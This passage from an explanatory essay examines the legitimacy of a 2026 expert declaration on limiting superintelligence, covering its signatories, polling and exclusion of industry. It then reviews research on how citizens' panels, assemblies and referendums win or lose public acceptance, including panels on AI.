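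Signatories agree only with "the spirit of" the principles, so a person can sign while rejecting some of them. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a union body, signed on those terms and published a separate statement. It asked for stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in how companies develop AI, and warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable. The shared text barely covers these concerns, which were central for workers. A supplementary statement like this lets outsiders see what a group gave up to join.

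### What a signature shows

Hardin's announcement on 4 March named 11 individual supporters and mentioned over 100 more. They included Bannon, Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 908 people and 313 organisations.

The larger number is a poor measure of how many people the organisations represent. Anyone could apply through a form on the website. An earlier version of the list included the American Federation of Teachers alongside a travel blog, a maker of guitar pickups and several one-person businesses, and some names appeared twice.

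Even a large union's signature is ambiguous. The institute originally announced that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had signed, and *The Verge* later corrected its story because the Tech Institute is a separate entity. Weingarten's signature shows that she thinks the declaration is good for teachers, or at least that supporting it will not lose her much support among them, but not that most teachers want to prohibit superintelligence. The organisations had five weeks between the meeting and publication to consult their members, but neither the declaration nor the announcement mentions that any organisation held a vote.

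A leader's signature still matters because she answers to her members, who can complain or vote her out, and she can ask them to write to legislators. A public-interest member of GMAG answered only to the minister. Weingarten told Nguyen that one union could put only limited pressure on politicians, but that unions and religious groups together, with allies from the other party, would make them nervous. Such pressure may be the most realistic reason to collect leaders' signatures, and it does not require every member to agree.

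### The institute's poll

To gauge wider public opinion, the organisers commissioned an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, after the meeting but before publication. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% preferred the declaration's general approach and 10% preferred the alternative. The declaration's approach was chosen by 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters.

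The survey of 1,004 people was about as precise as a simple random sample of 435. A simple random sample of 1,004 has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, but the institute gives 4.7, and the margin is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the sample size. The difference probably comes from weighting, in which pollsters count some answers more heavily to make the sample resemble the electorate. The 70-point gap is still much larger than the margin of error.

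The wording is a bigger problem. In one description, humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, nobody gains too much power and companies answer for harm. In the other, AI moves fast, there are few heavy rules and markets decide what works. A voter who cared only about protecting children would probably choose the first, and so would one who wanted to shut down the whole industry. Neither description mentions possible downsides of the limits, such as slower medical research or China taking the lead.

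The survey also asked about individual principles. On superintelligence, 69% agreed with a prohibition until scientists and the public were satisfied, and 9% disagreed. These answers are better evidence than answers to the general question, but people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they hear no argument against it. No independent pollster seems to have asked the same questions.

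People can also support a limit without caring much about it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, which signed the declaration, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and effects on relationships. A politician who saw both results might reasonably promise to protect children from chatbots and leave superintelligence for later.

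Even perfectly worded questions would have measured support for the principles, not for how the organisers arrived at them. The German experiment on trade agreements suggests some people would have liked the same principles less if they had first read about a secret meeting in a hotel.

### The cost of leaving out industry

Leaving out the AI companies almost certainly made agreement easier. If about 85 of the 90 participants supported criminal penalties for executives, adding ten opponents from AI companies would have lowered support from 94% to 85%, and the clause would have failed the 90% test that the same institute used in 2017.

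The obvious drawback of the New Orleans declaration is that the people who would have to obey its limits had promised nothing. But inviting such people to Asilomar in 2017 had not secured much restraint. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the Asilomar principles, including the one against cutting corners on safety, and then led companies that raced each other. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, presents the declaration as a response to that experience. AI companies' later commitments to governments were also easiest to keep when they demanded little of them.

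GMAG had included industry, which gave employers a place to argue for looser rules as well as a reason to cooperate, but it was the law that bound them. The New Orleans participants also wanted legislation, which does not need the consent of the companies it regulates. Excluding the industry may still cause problems, because legislators will ask whether the rules are workable and the companies' engineers know most about that. It might be sensible to agree on the aims without the industry and then question its engineers in public about the details.

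Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led Microsoft's work on AI, has since signed. His signature suggests that some executives can accept the spirit of the text, but it does not commit Microsoft to anything.

### Looking for an effect on the law

Florida is the most promising place to look for one. On 9 March, five days after publication, the institute announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with it to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companions, according to a notice beside Hardin's announcement. The arrangement shows that the institute had access to the governor, but it must have taken some time to negotiate, so the declaration can hardly have started it.

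DeSantis also wanted a state law that would require a parent's permission for children to open accounts with companion chatbots. Spitfire News reports that members of Humans First, one of the signatories, went to the house speaker's office to demand that he pass it. The bill cleared the state senate, but the speaker said the house would not vote on it, despite its broad coalition of supporters.

It will be hard to tell whether the declaration led to any later law. In February the institute had also started an advertising campaign for AI regulation in five other states, with a budget of up to $8 million. If one of those states passes a law on chatbots, the advertisements, the declaration and parents' own anger could all plausibly have caused it. There would be stronger evidence of the declaration's influence if a legislator adopted wording found only in it, or changed position after hearing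 from a signatory.

### Different guests, different priorities

Just before the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the TUC, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain about its guest list and agenda. They said that he had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the summit focused on remote dangers from the most advanced systems instead of harms such as unfair dismissal by algorithm. Some research institutes and campaign groups did attend, including the Future of Life Institute, but the critics argued that these groups could not speak for workers.

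Including more groups may change the priorities in unexpected ways. Before the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

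This seems to contradict the complaint about Bletchley, where outsiders thought the officials were too preoccupied with safety, but the two meetings involved different governments. A few rich countries and large companies shaped the discussion at Bletchley, while the Geneva meeting was open to all 193 members of the United Nations, many of which are more worried about missing out on AI. "Safety" is also a broad word. A union might mean protection from a biased hiring program, and a research institute might mean control of superintelligence.

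The rankings show how easily an organiser could get a different result by inviting only one kind of participant. Officials meeting privately might have agreed that capacity-building came first, while campaigners might have agreed on safety, and either group could honestly have reported a consensus. The rankings come from people who chose to write in, so they do not measure world opinion, and a low rank does not mean that a group was indifferent.

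People who send written submissions also have less influence than those with a seat at the meeting. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion under the Chatham House Rule, without naming participants. Participants welcomed the chance for poorer countries to shape the debate, but some found the Geneva session abstract. The dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

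## Whether citizens' panels can win wider consent

Organisers of a citizens' panel pick ordinary people at random, give them time and information, and ask what they recommend. Random selection is meant to make the panel resemble the whole population more closely than union leaders, who answer to their members, or people who send in written submissions, who speak only for themselves. If a panel approved an expert agreement, people who distrust both scientists and campaigners might find it easier to accept, although a panel is also a small group that leaves out nearly everyone.

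### How a panel works

Organisers usually send invitations to thousands of random addresses. They draw the members from those who accept, and adjust the draw so the panel matches the population in age, sex, region and sometimes education. Most people decline. Only 3% of those invited to the G1000, a Belgian panel, agreed to come, and 70% of those then selected turned up, according to Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*.

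The larger and longer panels are usually called citizens' assemblies. In 2004 the government of the Canadian province of British Columbia set one up to review how the province elected its legislature. Its members included a man and a woman from each electoral district. They spent alternate weekends for about three months learning about voting systems, then held public hearings, and then spent another three months choosing a system. Outsiders could watch, and all the materials were online. More than 90% of the members backed the final proposal (Warren and Gastil, 2015, *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*).

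In Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin designed, members fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after the discussions. The result is a record of how opinions changed, including those of the minority, rather than a joint text. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017), in *Introduction*, contrast this with smaller panels that end with something like an agreed statement.

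For one such poll, "America in One Room", organisers brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas in September 2019. A control group of 844 only answered questionnaires. Over a long weekend, the participants discussed proposals on five subjects in groups of about 13 and questioned experts with opposing views. Before the event, Republicans and Democrats were extremely far apart on 26 of the proposals. By the end, their average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of them, according to *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024).

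Unlike poll respondents, members of a citizens' assembly can ask for a clause to be rewritten. But they may feel pressure to agree, much as experts do when they have to approve a text quickly.

### What members know and the public does not

Like experts at a closed meeting, panel members learn things that people at home have not heard, and may reach conclusions that those people find strange. The members may not keep those conclusions either. Fishkin's team scored the Dallas participants' views on the 26 divisive proposals from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and asked again ten months later.

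| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later | Share of the change that had gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 72% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 84% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 85% |

Compared with the control group, the effect on participants' policy views seems to have disappeared over time. Fishkin and colleagues do not see this as a problem, because a poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. They also found lasting differences in how participants voted, which they attribute to greater political engagement. But organisers who want a panel to win over the public have more reason to worry. If people who spent a weekend on the arguments return to their earlier views once they are home, a newspaper report of their conclusions is unlikely to change other people's views for long.

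### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that panels should not have the power to decide. One reason she considers for giving them that power is that members make better decisions because they have studied the question. But by that reasoning a committee of specialists might do better still, and the public would in effect be deferring to a small elite.

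The other reason is that the members are like everyone else. Lafont accepts this on the first day. By the last day they have changed their minds, as intended, and no longer speak for people who have not. They also disagree with each other. Suppose a panel of 100 votes 60 to 40 to let laboratories resume a risky kind of experiment. A resident who was against it cannot tell which side she would have joined, because both sides heard the same evidence. Lafont calls having to accept the result anyway "blind deference".

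Lafont does see a use for panels as advisers. A minority that had been losing an argument could reopen it by pointing to a panel that adopted the minority's view after hearing both sides.

Warren and Gastil had argued two years earlier that deciding to trust someone is itself a judgment that people can make well or badly. Patients trust doctors without studying medicine, because they can find out whether a doctor is qualified. Similarly, a voter can ask whether a panel's members share her interests and did the work. Those questions are much easier to answer than which voting system or containment level is right. Fishkin and Mansbridge, who respond to Lafont directly, ask why people who accept the decisions of majorities that have not deliberated should take a deliberating majority any less seriously.

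That comparison leaves out the fact that the losers in an ordinary vote at least had a vote, while the losers from a panel's decision had only a tiny chance of being picked for the panel. Lafont therefore seems right about panels whose decisions are binding, but her objection is much weaker when a panel only advises. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, her later reply to critics, separates political, reflective and informational kinds of blind deference. A voter who follows a panel's advice in a referendum may know little of its reasoning, but she can still vote the other way.

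The objection applies even more strongly to a closed expert meeting, whose participants were not like the public in the first place.

Ballange (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which a panel can be trusted only if its discussions are open to the public throughout and its members can justify the result to people who did not take part. Irish assemblies have compromised by broadcasting the experts' presentations and keeping the small-group discussions private. This protects members who want to think aloud, but it would not meet Ballange's requirement for openness.

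### What happens when officials ignore the panel

In *Scaling Up?* (2022), Germann, Marien and Muradova tested how outsiders react to a citizens' panel. In the winter of 2020–2021, they asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. Each respondent then read a story in which the final decision went against the preference they had just stated.

In a third of the stories, there was no panel. In another third, a panel had disagreed with the reader and recommended the decision that was made. In the remaining third, a panel had agreed with the reader and been overruled. The stories also differed in whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

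| What the story included | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| A panel whose advice was followed (compared with no panel) | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| A panel whose advice was rejected (compared with no panel) | +0.45 | +0.14, which could be chance |
| A referendum (compared with parliament) | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Rejecting the panel's advice halved the gain in fairness and eliminated the gain in acceptance. It made little difference whether politicians or voters rejected it. Ignoring a panel did not leave people more hostile than having no panel, although Germann mentions another experiment in which it did. The benefits of a panel occurred mainly among people with little trust in politicians, whom an expert group would also find hardest to reach.

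Governments often reject what panels recommend. The French government turned down 53% of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate and weakened or changed another 37%, which left about a tenth intact.

### Whether it matters who is on the panel

In late 2022 Germann gave 1,308 Irish residents a similar story about a basic income. This time the story varied who sat on the panel. Parliament always decided against what the respondent wanted, and when the story included a panel, the panel had recommended the same decision. The table shows the gain over a decision without a panel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

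| Membership of the panel | Perceived fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matched the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many people from the other side | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many people from the other side | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A small imbalance removed at least half of the panel's benefit, and a large imbalance of opinion removed all of it. Even graduates did not like a panel with too many graduates.

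This is a demanding standard, because even a fair lottery for a small panel often produces an error of five points or more. If the public is evenly split and organisers draw 100 people at random, one side will be overrepresented by at least five points about 37% of the time. With 523 people, as in Dallas, the chance falls to about 2%. Organisers of a small panel can reduce the problem by asking people's opinions before the draw and balancing the membership accordingly, but they rarely do.

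People may care less about who sits on a panel when the panel is real than when it is hypothetical. In 2022 Luxembourg's government set up a climate assembly with 60 members and 40 substitutes. While it was meeting, researchers surveyed 2,250 residents and gave most of them one true fact about who was taking part. Some read that 40% of the members had a master's degree, compared with 30% of the population. Others read that 77% of the members put the environment before jobs, while about half of residents put the economy first.

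None of these facts clearly changed people's average willingness to accept the assembly's recommendations, which was about 6 out of 10. But residents who initially favoured the assembly became less willing when they learned that it had too few people with little education, or too many supporters of the government or of climate action. Doubters became more willing, from 5.9 to 6.4, when they read that Luxembourg nationals had exactly their fair share of places.

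Unlike those in the Irish experiment, the people in Luxembourg had not lost anything yet, because the assembly had not published its recommendations. An unbalanced membership probably does the most damage after an unpopular decision, when opponents have a reason to publicise the imbalance.

### Trust in people like oneself

Warren and Gastil's case for trusting panels depends partly on people believing that the members share their interests, which is easier if the members seem similar to them. A survey in Northern Ireland suggests that many people do see panel members as similar to themselves. In March 2019 researchers at Queen's University Belfast brought 49 people together for a day to discuss whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join the Republic of Ireland, one of the most divisive questions there. That summer the researchers described the event to 1,018 other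 residents and asked how far the members were "people like me". The average answer was 6.1 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for politicians.

People who rated the panel's members one point more similar to themselves were about 0.57 points more willing to accept its result, after controlling for whether they wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. This does not show that similarity caused the acceptance, since people who already like the idea of a panel may be more inclined to say that its members resemble them. Northern Ireland had also been without a working government for more than two years, which probably lowered the politicians' score.

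American voters were less enthusiastic. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, surveyed people in Oregon, Massachusetts and California before the 2018 elections. In each state a panel of about 20 citizens had studied a ballot measure and written a one-page statement for voters. Average trust in such panels was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 25% trusted them to make decisions for the wider public, and 39% did not. Telling people that the members had been randomly selected did not raise trust, and telling them that the panel had heard from campaigners on both sides slightly lowered it.

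The statements could still change people's minds. In Oregon, 54% of those who read only the official pamphlet supported a plan to borrow money for affordable housing, and 27% opposed it. Among those who also read the panel's statement, 36% supported it and 49% opposed it. In Massachusetts, the statement did not change voting intentions but improved people's knowledge of the facts. These effects were about as large among people who distrusted panels as among people who trusted them.

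The readers seem to have found the panel's information useful, rather than simply deferring to the panel at all. This is awkward for both sides of the argument about deference. If so, an expert group might gain more from a clear page of findings written by ordinary people than from saying that a panel approved its text.

The effect is smaller in a real election, where many people never read the statement. Oregon voters passed the housing measure with 59% of the vote, although most of the panel had opposed it, and Californians rejected a measure that most of their panel had supported. In 2010 an Oregon panel voted 21 to 3 against longer compulsory prison sentences. In an online experiment, the panel's statement cut support from about two-thirds to 40%, as Warren and Gastil report. In the election, the measure still passed with about 57% of the vote.

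### Referendums in Canada and Ireland

Referendums are a harder test than surveys because voters hear from opponents and the result counts.

| Referendum | What the panel proposed | What voters were asked to approve | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | A new voting system, the single transferable vote | The same | 57.7% (60% needed) |
| British Columbia, 2009 | As in 2005 | The same | 39% |
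| Ireland, 2018 | Letting parliament make the law on abortion | The same | 66.4% |
| Ireland, 2024, family | Protecting families not based on marriage | Recognising families founded on "other durable relationships" | 32.3% |
| Ireland, 2024, care | A duty to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the community | A duty to "strive to support" care within families | 26.1% |

In British Columbia, most voters knew little about the proposed voting system in 2005. Surveys found that many judged it by who proposed it, and that the more people knew about the citizens' assembly, the more likely they were to vote yes. Warren and Gastil think support collapsed by 2009 because the public had forgotten the assembly, which is plausible, but other things had changed too. Reform had seemed urgent in 2005 because one party had won 77 of the 79 seats in 2001 with under 58% of the vote, and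 it seemed less urgent by 2009. Opponents also had public money for their campaign in 2009.

Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum is the usual example of success. An assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, met over five weekends to discuss the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, most of them with a time limit. Many politicians thought this was far ahead of public opinion. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposals and settled on a limit of 12 weeks, and the government published an outline of the law before the referendum. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban.

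Opinion had been moving for years, so the assembly probably did not create that majority. It may have done more to persuade politicians that they could safely hold the vote. According to a survey that Germann and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly and around half could identify its main features, which is unusually high awareness for a citizens' panel.

The two referendums of March 2024 also began with an assembly of 99 citizens, this time on gender equality. The constitution says the state should try to ensure that mothers do not have to go out to work and neglect their "duties in the home". In 2021 the assembly recommended replacing this with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and in the wider community. A parliamentary committee drafted wording along those lines. But the government's version required the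 state only to "strive" to support care, which some carers and disabled people thought would give them nothing they could enforce. It also covered only care that family members give each other.

The government followed the assembly's recommendation on the family more closely. The members had asked for protection "not limited to the marital family", and the government's text extended it beyond marriage. But the government itself added the phrase "durable relationships", and ministers struggled to say which relationships would count. The assembly had also wanted the constitution to mention gender equality explicitly, but the government did not put that to a vote.

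Nearly all the large parties supported both changes, but voters heavily rejected them. The redrafting does not fully explain the defeat. Some voters disliked the whole idea, and the family proposal lost by more than two to one even though it kept the assembly's main point. Still, the government had little basis for claiming the assembly's authority for wording its members had never seen.

A panel's support was not enough to win over voters in 2015 either. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians had backed same-sex marriage by a large majority and a lower minimum age for presidents by a narrow one. On the same day, 62% of voters approved same-sex marriage and 73% rejected the lower age limit. The size of a panel's majority may therefore be worth publishing.

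### Panels on risky technologies

Denmark was early to use lay panels on technology. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a body set up by parliament, asked a small group of citizens to question experts on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. The organisers recruited them through advertisements rather than by lottery. The panel opposed genetic engineering in animals, and parliament then left such work out of a national research programme. Parliament had a spending decision to make at the time, so it could use the panel's report.

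Panels on AI have mostly lacked this advantage. A partial exception was in England in 2019, when the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, helped commission two juries of 18 people to consider when an AI system should have to explain its decisions. Jurors mostly put accuracy first in medicine, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator was already writing guidance on the subject, and in the version it published in 2020 it told organisations to take the setting into account.

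Later panels have had less direct routes to a decision. During the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public to follow the public events around it. The panel asked for citizens to have a role in governing AI, but the governments at the summit had not commissioned its advice. In early 2024, Belgium's foreign ministry convened 60 randomly selected people to write a vision for AI in Europe, after European negotiators had agreed on the main AI law.

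Companies have commissioned panels too. In 2023 Meta worked with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford on a Deliberative Poll about chatbots, with more than 1,500 participants in four countries. Unlike a university or a campaign group, Meta could put the results into practice immediately, but it was also free to ignore them.

In November 2025, a panel of 40 citizens met in French-speaking Switzerland and produced 20 proposals on artificial intelligence. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. The organisers published the proposals with a survey of 734 residents in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026). Neither university can turn the proposals into law, and critics could point out that one organiser is a centre for AI research.

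Ireland may go further and hold a citizens' assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee on AI included one among the 85 recommendations of its first report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. It repeated the request in June 2026, as Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The committee's vice-chair belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, so he was in effect lobbying his own government.

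In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that calls for a permanent assembly on AI. The recommendation came from stakeholders rather than citizens picked by lot, so it does not show whether the public wants such an assembly.

### Where a panel would fit

Organisers could use a panel before the experts meet to find out which dangers people want discussed. Citizens might well have put weapons or commercial use on the agenda at Asilomar. But they would have found it hard to say much about the rules, because none had been proposed yet.

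The most useful time to convene a citizens' panel is probably after the experts have a draft and before a government adopts it. Members could then question the people who wrote it and anyone who voted against it. The Cambridge review board worked roughly this way, except that its members were appointed and the federal rules were already in force. By then, a city could add precautions but not change the national text.

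Suppose scientists drafted a rule that no company may train an AI system above a certain size until outsiders have tested it. A panel of forty citizens meeting over a few weekends could judge whether the extra safety was worth a delay in new medicines and who should be held responsible if the tests failed, but not whether the tests would work. A national panel would also represent only one country, and its approval would not stop a foreign company from going ahead.

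The Irish experiments suggest that whoever commissions the panel should say beforehand who will respond to its advice and by when. The panel could publish its vote and a page of findings, with the minority's reasons, for people who would rather judge the arguments than trust the members. If ministers later had to change the wording, they could call the members back for a day and ask whether the new version still matched their recommendation.
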